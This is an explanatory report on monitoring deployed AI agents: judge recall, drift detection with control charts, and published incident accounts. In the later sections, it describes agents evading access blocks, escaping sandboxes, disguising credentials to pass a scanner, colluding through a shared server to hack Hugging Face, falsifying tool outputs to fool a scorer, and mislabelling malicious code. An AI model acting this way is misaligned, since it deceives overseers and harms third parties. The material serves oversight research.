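| With a second review that repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 525 | 13% | 19 |

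The second row assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If half of the false flags come from traces that would mislead any reader, and the reviewer accepts all of those, only 13% of the flags the reviewer accepts are right. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor second review. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the same judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, 32 of which were not flagged in any of the three answers. A reviewer with different evidence, such as the payment provider's records, is less likely to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

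Zhang and colleagues report that reviewers raised 147 suspected problems in one batch of conversations. In a second review, a verifier instructed to refute each one confirmed 85 (58%).

The second review can only discard flags, so it cannot recover the 10 violations that the monitor missed, and in this example it wrongly dismisses another nine. At five minutes per trace, reviewing 1,089 flags would take an employee about 91 hours. The shop could accept that workload for payments to strangers but probably not for impolite replies.

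### What the agent's written reasoning adds

If a trace includes the agent's written reasoning, it can show why the agent took a step. If the refund agent skips the date check, the log of tool calls shows only that the check is missing. The reasoning might show that the agent misread the policy, or that it knew the rule and ignored it. The shop would fix the first problem by rewording the policy and would worry more about the second. Reasoning can also expose a fault before the agent acts on it.

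Mohammadi cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which monitors that read the agent's reasoning could far outperform those that saw only actions and outputs. But *GroundEval* ignores the reasoning because it may not reflect how the agent really decided. The reasoning can omit the deciding factor or give a respectable reason for a choice made on other grounds. Harmless reasoning is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaved well, though an admission that it is about to break a rule is stronger evidence of misbehaviour. *PreAct-Bench* notes research in which models pursued a hidden aim while evading detection.

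How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. A company that replaces the model inside its agent should therefore test its monitor again, even if the monitor has not changed. To find out what the reasoning contributes, the company could have the judge score the same runs with and without it.

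The same caution applies to the judge's explanations. Mohammadi's judge missed invented promises 41 times, and in 11 of those cases it had mentioned the false sentence and accepted it. The small judge that flagged almost everything still named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct flags, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that the decision to flag depended on the evidence.

### What fixed rules contribute

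People who prefer fixed rules can argue that a program doesn't misread a trace, gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing and isn't affected by how confident a reply sounds. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types and flagged none of the clean runs. They missed every fault of the other two types, because no rule required the agent to read the policy before acting and none examined the wording of the reply.

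Adding a rule can cause false alarms. Mohammadi later wrote one that required the full sequence of steps. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and it flagged no clean scripted run. But when a model acted as the agent, the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. A program can apply a rule perfectly and still raise many false alarms if the rule is stricter than the company intended. A cruder guard in *StepShield*, which matched patterns, did worse, with a false-alarm rate of 78%.

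Running the eight rules alongside the judge that checked each step would have caught 259 of the 300 planted faults, only two more than the judge alone. Both missed the other 41, which were all invented promises. Mohammadi knew about these misses only because the faults were planted.

### Measuring what a judge misses

Many tests of a judge don't measure its recall, including the manual checks Cao and colleagues made of their judge. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs can provide an estimate of recall when violations are common. In the example with 100,000 requests, however, only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged runs contain violations. Someone who read a random 1,000 of those runs would have about a 10% chance of finding any.

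The shop therefore needs a set of violations found without the judge, because a set built from the judge's own flags would leave out the violations it misses. Customers complain about refunds that never arrived, banks report disputed payments, and auditors compare payments with the verification provider's own log. Testers can also pose as strangers with a stolen order number. The shop would then run the judge on the traces of these cases and count how many it flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall on such cases is probably between 82% and 95%.

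Each source of cases has a bias. Complaints reveal only violations that harmed someone, so they won't include a skipped check on a genuine customer. Planted cases cover only the faults testers thought of, and the gap between Mohammadi's 44 out of 50 and 6 out of 13 suggests they can be too easy. Human reviewers also miss faults. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. Using cases from several sources and reporting a separate figure for each kind of violation would give a fairer estimate, since a judge that finds every skipped check may miss nearly every false promise.

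The false-alarm rate needs its own test on ordinary runs that people have confirmed as clean. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require the judge to review about 3,000 of these runs without flagging any.

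## Whether a change in behaviour means something is wrong

A judge model that reads one run at a time can miss a change that appears only across thousands of runs. To find such changes, a company can compare its agent's recent behaviour with a baseline from the agent's past. The comparison needs only counts from the traces, not written rules or labelled violations. But it shows only that the agent's behaviour has changed, and the change may be an improvement. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the unsolved problems in monitoring deployed AI.

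### What a baseline records

To build a baseline, the shop chooses a period, measures a few quantities and records how much they vary from day to day. Any of these quantities can rise for good or bad reasons.

| Quantity | Harmless reason for a rise | Harmful reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate (share of runs passed to an employee) | Customers bring harder cases after Christmas | The agent gives up too early |
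| Run length | A new policy requires an extra check | The agent repeats the same lookup |
| Refusal rate | More customers ask after the 30 days are over | The agent misreads purchase dates |
| Verification's share of tool calls | More customers want refunds | Codes don't arrive and the agent keeps sending them |

A drop in escalations is just as ambiguous. The agent may be handling more cases itself because its instructions have improved, or it may be paying strangers whose requests it used to pass to an employee.

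### Control charts and cumulative sums

Suppose the refund agent handles 500 runs a day and passes 4% of them to an employee. Even if nothing changes, the daily rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 percentage points. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots each day's rate and raises an alarm when the rate is more than three standard deviations from the average. Here the limits are about 1.4% and 6.6%, and a steady agent's rate crosses them roughly once a year.

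A jump to 8% would cross the upper limit on about six days in seven. But a lasting rise to 5%, which means five extra escalations a day, would cross it on only about one day in 21. The chart is slow to detect small changes because it compares each day with the limit separately, so a run of slightly high days does not trigger it.

A cumulative-sum chart adds those days up. If *x* is the number of escalations on day *t*, the running total is:

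S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x − 22.5)

The 22.5 is halfway between the 20 escalations expected at 4% and the 25 expected at 5%. While the rate is 4%, the total keeps falling back to zero. At 5% it grows by about 2.5 a day. Suppose the shop sets the alarm at 20 and the rate rises to about 5%:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalations** | 26 | 22 | 28 | 25 | 24 | 27 | 23 | 29 |
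| **Running total** | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 24.0 |

The total passes 20 on the eighth day, although no single day reaches the 34 escalations that would trigger the control chart. With a threshold of 20, the method takes eight or nine days on average to detect the rise, and it raises a false alarm less than once a year. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

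Both calculations assume that only chance makes one day differ from another, but Mondays may bring harder requests than Saturdays. If the underlying rate varies from day to day by about one percentage point, the control chart will raise a false alarm about every three weeks. The shop can reduce these false alarms by comparing Mondays with Mondays. It should also limit the number of charts, because even with a steady underlying rate, 12 independent charts would together produce about one false alarm a month.

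### Changes in the mix and order of tool calls

The mix of tool calls is a distribution, so the shop needs a way to compare two sets of percentages.

| Tool | Baseline | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 40% | 45% |
| Verification | 25% | 25% |
| Date check | 20% | 12% |
| Refund | 15% | 18% |

The total variation distance is one measure of the change, calculated as half the sum of the differences. Here it is 8 percentage points, so at least 8% of calls would have to switch tools to turn one mix into the other. A chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain the difference. With 2,000 calls this week, the test statistic is about 88, far above 7.8, the value it would exceed 5% of the time by chance alone. With 100 calls and the same percentages, it is 4.4, which is below that threshold. The test also assumes calls are independent, but one odd run can contain many calls, so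 comparing whole runs is safer.

Neither number shows that date checks per refund have halved, from 1.33 to 0.67, which is the most worrying change. Both would also stay the same if the agent started to pay before verifying, because the mix of calls would not change. Edit distance would detect the new order because it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of calls into another.

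*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines such statistics into an index of 12 measures, where 1 means perfect stability. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Because the index is an average, it can hide a severe change in one measure. If the measure of tool order fell to zero and the other 11 stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.92. The baseline is also only the first 20 interactions, and an event that occurs in 4% of runs has a 44% chance of not occurring in the first 20.

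### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline compares every week with the same early period, while a rolling one compares it with a recent period, such as the previous four weeks. Suppose the refund agent's escalation rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The four-week average rises too, so the expected gap between it and the current rate stays at 0.25 points. With 3,500 runs a week, an alarm needs a gap of about 1.1 points, and the chance of that in any given week is only about 1%. The rate could pass 9% within a year with little or no warning. A fixed baseline would probably reveal the rise within about 11 weeks.

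However, a fixed baseline becomes outdated when the agent's work changes. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the agent may rightly pass 6% of cases to employees because more customers object. The old control chart would raise an alarm on about one day in four, and employees would learn to ignore the alarms. The shop could keep both kinds of baseline, and replace the fixed one only after someone reads a sample of recent runs and confirms that the new behaviour is acceptable.

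### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, had got worse since its release. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions on questions such as whether 17077 is a prime number, and found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, both versions were guessing, and the only change was which answer they guessed.

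They distinguished capability, which is what a model can do, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is expensive and takes months. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out a capability or suppress it. They therefore argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability.

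In a revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. On this expanded set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what a model would score by always answering "composite". Its average response shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version no longer worked through the steps when asked to. The older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The two tests differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composite numbers with a factor below 30. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its 84.0% overall implies about 70% on the composites. Roughly 67% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, so it could have got nearly all of that score from the last digit alone. The March version could therefore spot easy composites but probably not hard ones. The June version no longer showed this skill with that prompt, though another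 prompt might have brought it back.

A change in behaviour can harm users even if the capability remains. The June version added explanatory text around its code, so the code failed a test of whether it would run as delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test didn't check whether the code itself was correct, but they accepted that a product built on the old format might break. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

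Since then, researchers have made it much cheaper to detect that a model has changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and tests whether its average log probability has shifted. The method can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model's parameters have changed or that they haven't. Neither hypothesis is about quality, so a company that receives an alarm still has to test whether its agent does the job worse.

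### How Anthropic lost quality twice

Anthropic has published two accounts of real quality loss. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers that run Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) concerns changes to products including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

| Cause | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for longer texts | From 5 August 2025; first fix on 4 September | Worse replies from Sonnet 4 |
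| Wrong server configuration | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Fault in a compiler | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
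| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

In 2025, benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all missed the faults. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred.

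The first fault also started small, affecting 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. If the fault raised an affected request's chance of failure from 10% to 50%, the overall failure rate would have risen to only 10.3% at first and to 16.4% in that worst hour. The average would have hidden the first rise, but a separate chart for each type of server could have shown it. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

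Users' complaints exposed the problem. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation until later that month, when they became more frequent and persistent. It then promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems.

Users again noticed the problems first in 2026, and Anthropic did not initially reproduce them in its evaluations or through its staff's use of the product. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

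The memory bug is the strongest argument for tracking behaviour. A change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour, instead cleared it on every later turn. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. A baseline for repeated tool calls, with separate figures for sessions that had been idle, might have revealed the bug sooner, but this is a guess because Anthropic gives no counts of tool calls. Tracking the model's log probabilities would not have helped, because the fault was in the program around the model and direct access to the model was unaffected.

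The other two changes in 2026 were deliberate. Anthropic had correctly predicted from its tests that lower reasoning effort would make the agent slightly less intelligent and much faster. But users valued intelligence more than Anthropic had assumed, which no baseline could have shown. The instruction to write shorter messages was supposed to change behaviour, so a chart showing shorter messages would have looked like success. The instruction also made the agent worse at coding, which Anthropic found only when it removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations.

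These accounts cover only changes that the company's checks missed, so they don't show how many others the checks caught. They also don't show that user complaints are generally reliable, since a company is unlikely to publish a post-mortem about a groundless complaint.

### Long runs and failed runs

A shop's agent that suddenly takes twice as many steps as usual is not necessarily in trouble. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 51 tasks that required installing and running the software behind published research. They concluded that the length of a trajectory does not predict success.

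| Model | Average steps | Success rate | Tokens in successful runs | Tokens in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 51.0% | 1.63 million | 2.69 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 47.1% | 1.84 million | 2.36 million |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.8 | 27.5% | 1.49 million | 2.94 million |
| Grok-4.20 | 15.2 | 11.8% | 0.42 million | 0.80 million |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.7 | 7.8% | 0.45 million | 0.66 million |

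DeepSeek and Gemini took about the same number of steps, but DeepSeek succeeded far more often. These figures are averages from a comparison of five models, whereas operators usually compare an agent with its own earlier runs. Within every model, failed runs used more tokens than successful ones. Unusually high token use is therefore some evidence of failure, although difficult tasks may cause both.

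Across models the pattern is almost the reverse, since the two models with the shortest runs succeeded least often. A limit based on one model could therefore mislead a company that switches to another. The choice of measure also matters within a single model. GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs used more tokens than its successful ones but took less time (5.8 minutes against 10.2), because it often stopped too early.

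The length of a run also depends on how an agent uses its tools. Grok issued only about 10 commands per task, but they contained about 115 smaller operations. Gemini rarely set a time limit for its commands, so its runs included many extra steps spent waiting.

How agents responded to an error was more informative. After a failed command, they inspected the logs or changed the command 53% of the time in successful runs and 36% in failed ones. In failed runs, they more often waited or tried the same thing again. But a baseline for repeated attempts would also miss many failures. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success.

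### Goal drift in controlled experiments

Experiments can show whether an agent departs from its instructions over a long run, because the researchers know what it should be doing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. Each agent had to pursue either profit or low emissions, which required different shares. It then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

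The drift score compares the agent with a baseline run that has no such pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its available budget in the right shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. Four models given a brief statement of the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them explicitly to ignore emissions reduced the drift sharply.

In another version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Some agents bought the right shares after the switch but failed to sell the old ones. Arike and colleagues found that drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. A monitor that checks only for forbidden purchases would miss drift through inaction.

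The tests suggest that agents drift mainly because they imitate earlier steps in their own record. Inserting one token repeated many times caused little drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Filling the record with examples of meaningless replies caused more drift. However, most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models it tested, all from 2025. But when these models took over from the weaker GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. A shop could create the same risk by letting a cheap agent start each conversation and a stronger one finish it.

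Menon and colleagues also replaced an agent's goal halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Comparing their behaviour with earlier steps would have shown perfect stability, although it should have changed. Goals in these experiments are unusually clear-cut, and a smaller experiment with a hospital queue suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

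Rath reports much larger effects, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% among drifting systems. These figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed agents, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much damage drift causes.

### When the baseline is wrong

In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive of the security company Exabeam argues that the baselines security teams use to detect stolen employee accounts don't suit agents. Most employees work regular hours, use a familiar set of applications and log in from the same places. An agent can legitimately work at 3 a.m. and call dozens of services within seconds, so limits based on human hours and volumes would raise constant false alarms. The executive recommends comparing each agent with its own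 past and checking whether its sequence of actions fits its purpose. The article contains no data, and Exabeam sells security products, but the argument is sound for the refund agent, because whether a refund is suspicious depends on whether a customer asked for it, not on the time of day.

Comparing an agent with its own past has the opposite weakness. Suppose the refund agent has skipped the date check in 10% of runs since its first day. The chart will be centred on 10%, and the agent can break the rule 50 times a day without triggering an alarm. If the shop then corrects the agent's instructions and the rate falls to 1%, the chart will raise an alarm about the improvement.

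The shop can't always avoid this by building the baseline from tests before launch. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. People should compare a random sample of live runs with the written rules before accepting a period as the baseline. If the agent skips the check in 10% of runs, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one such run. A sample of that size would usually miss much rarer faults.

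The shop can also keep a fixed set of old requests with known correct answers and give them to the agent again after an alarm. Because the requests haven't changed, a wave of January returns can't explain a different result. To reliably detect a fall in correct refunds from 95% to 90%, the shop would need about 430 requests before the change and the same number after. Detecting a smaller fall would take more requests. The set also has to include purchases too old for a refund.

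## What monitoring has caught and missed in deployed systems

Companies rarely publish what their monitors find in live use. OpenAI published three accounts in 2026. They cover a monitor that read tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's coding agents, a long-running model that the company temporarily withdrew from its staff, and a break-in at another company that OpenAI took nine days to trace to its own agents. The agents worked inside OpenAI rather than for customers, but they acted on real systems.

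### A monitor for internal coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can access some of the company's systems. Such agents are hard to supervise because they can read the code and documentation of their safeguards, and might try to change those safeguards.

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitor as a judge model built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity, and people then review the case. It reads each session only after it ends, within 30 minutes.

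The delay between a harmful action and an alert can be much longer than that. If an agent deletes a folder ten minutes into a three-hour session, staff may learn of it more than three hours later. OpenAI acknowledges that a faster monitor would be more useful for security, and that such a monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

In five months, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately pursues a hidden aim. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. If "tens of millions" of runs means at least 20 million, that is at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs.

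In one case, the system blocked an agent's attempt to gain access. The agent tried several ways around the block and disguised what it was doing, then switched to a method that complied with the restrictions. Someone who scored only the finished work might have found nothing wrong. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

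### Why matching employee reports does not establish recall

The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and some they had not. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of all misbehaviour the monitor finds.

Checking a monitor against employee reports can overestimate its recall, because employees report only what they notice, such as an agent breaking something or announcing that it is working around a block. A judge model probably finds these cases easy too. A monitor that flagged all of 20 reported cases would probably have a recall of at least 86% if those cases were a random sample of all misbehaviour. But suppose there were 100 obvious violations and 100 subtle ones, and the monitor caught all of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones. If employees noticed only obvious violations, the monitor would catch every case they reported and still have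 a recall of 60%.

OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in separate tests where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says those tests were easier than real use in several respects.

The monitor also leaves less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered, mainly from custom or local setups. In 20 million runs, 0.1% would be 20,000, 20 times the number of moderate alerts. How much this matters depends on what the agents can do in those setups.

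When OpenAI published the results, critics objected that its latest model was monitoring itself and might not report its own misconduct if it began to scheme. A researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure collusion. He said that several monitors, including older models, checked every run. He still preferred the most powerful models as the main monitors, partly because the most common fault was an excessive focus on completing the task, or appearing to, rather than a secret plan.

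Another critic called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to devise such an attack, and the monitor should detect this in the agent's written reasoning. He also called such tests a high priority. His reply depends on the reasoning staying readable, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

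The critics also questioned OpenAI's statement that it had seen no motives beyond the original task. In one example, after receiving the same trivial question hundreds of times, an agent began replying with harmful instructions, which does not appear to have served the task. One critic suggested that OpenAI had meant that its agents showed no interest in what happened after the session, and the researcher agreed that this would have been a better description.

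### A long-running model that OpenAI withdrew

The monitor for coding agents reads a run after it ends, which is a serious limitation if the run lasts for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored their use. The model then misbehaved in ways existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

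In one run, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the contest's rules, entrants submit their results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point.

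The model had found a better training method, and several later record-holders cited its submission. A team that tracked only the contest score would have seen an improvement. A wider output check that included GitHub could have caught the fault. Other contestants had already seen and used the method by the time OpenAI withdrew the submission.

In another run, the model tried to get other contestants' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential, a piece of data that works like a password. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner, and said it was doing so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. The scanner examined one action at a time, so it did not take these statements into account.

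OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also built new evaluations from the incidents.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that it judged every missed action to be low severity. It gives no counts, so readers can't calculate the monitor's recall or false-alarm rate. The replays also varied, because the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour and OpenAI couldn't recreate the surroundings exactly.

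The severity ratings are questionable too. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out and did no damage. If OpenAI took that into account, it rated the result rather than the behaviour. By the same reasoning, a refund agent that tried to pay a stranger would get a minor rating if the payment system was down at the time.

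OpenAI restored limited access and reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The first version interrupted staff too often, so OpenAI has been adjusting it. Fewer interruptions can also mean more missed violations, so judging whether the adjustments helped would require counting both.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that agents in its research environment had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

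The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit a given flaw in a program. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. They used the server to post messages to each other and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face by using login details they found online and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

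*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

The table shows when people or monitoring systems noticed something, based mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

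| Date | What they noticed | Who or what noticed | Response | Time until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | OpenAI describes none | About 55 days |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | A security monitoring tool | Staff traced it to the test but advised that stopping the run was not required | 23 days |
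| 5 July | The package server had failed | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Staff rebuilt the server and cancelled the agents' credentials | 15 days |
| By 13 July | A break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | Hugging Face cut off access | 7 days |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to identity systems | A security monitoring tool | Staff began to stop the test the same day | 1 day |

The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days later, on 19 July, and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had cut the agents off within about two days of the first breach, without knowing whose they were.

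Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model helps the company separate real security signals from daily noise, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. Detection still took two days, while the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week.

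OpenAI's last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin to halt the test until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

### Why the earlier warnings did not prevent it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. These failures were partly due to poor judgment rather than poor detection. On 27 June, the responders already knew that agents in the test were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but they still advised that the run could continue.

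On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the server. The responders took the server offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. The information had existed inside the company since late May but had not reached those leaders.

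OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had also concentrated on coding agents rather than research tests. The company says its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim already knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The outside investigators had no mandate to assess the safeguards, so they didn't test the claim.

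An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed the alert. But most alerts about rare violations are false, so staff may also have to pause legitimate work when they can't disprove an alert in time.

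OpenAI has also tried its "auto-review" system on records of the incident. This system, which OpenAI already offers to customers, uses a second model to review tool calls that need special permission before those calls take effect. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined, so it could have prevented some of the damage. But an agent that keeps trying may need only one successful attempt.

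Outsiders have examined the earlier warnings less closely than the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a wider period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the events of May or assess how OpenAI responded.

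### What output tracking could have shown

ExploitGym scores would not have revealed the attack, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether an agent had submitted the right flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. The test would have counted those flags as successes if agents had submitted them.

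Many agents held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and get around this nonexistent behaviour check, rather than to steal answers.

If agents had used the calculated flags, a team that kept results for each task might have noticed. In OpenAI's own evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. A sudden success on one of them would have been a reason to read the run. An average score would probably have hidden it, since ten such successes would raise the average by only about one percentage point.

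The agents left messages, new administrator accounts and altered settings on the package server, and responders discovered the compromise from this kind of evidence on 5 July. A wider output check that routinely compared the server with its expected state could have found the compromise earlier, although it would not have shown why the agents were doing this.

The agents' reasoning showed why they attacked, and they often wrote that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI's three alerts came from a network scan, a server failure and unusual calls to identity systems, not from reading that reasoning. These conventional security signals don't require interpreting an agent's motives, and they work even when an agent writes nothing incriminating. Their weakness here was that they appeared only after the agents had done something conspicuous.

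### Altered records and misleading reports

Behaviour monitoring depends on an accurate trace, but in this incident some agents learned to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%.

All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. The preparations were also visible in the transcript, so a careful reader could tell something was wrong. But more skilful falsification would be harder to find, and the model that searched for altered records missed some that the investigators knew about. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they showed no sign of disguising their reasoning.

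OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its scorers or monitors use. This seems to conflict with the outside findings, though the two statements may refer to different runs. A log can also accurately record what a tool returned even when an agent has tampered with the tool itself. For the shop with the refund agent, the safer evidence is a record the agent can't reach, such as the payment provider's own list of refunds.

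Agents can also mislead people by describing their work falsely. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as something harmless. The code was available to inspect, but a reviewer who relied on the label would have been deceived.

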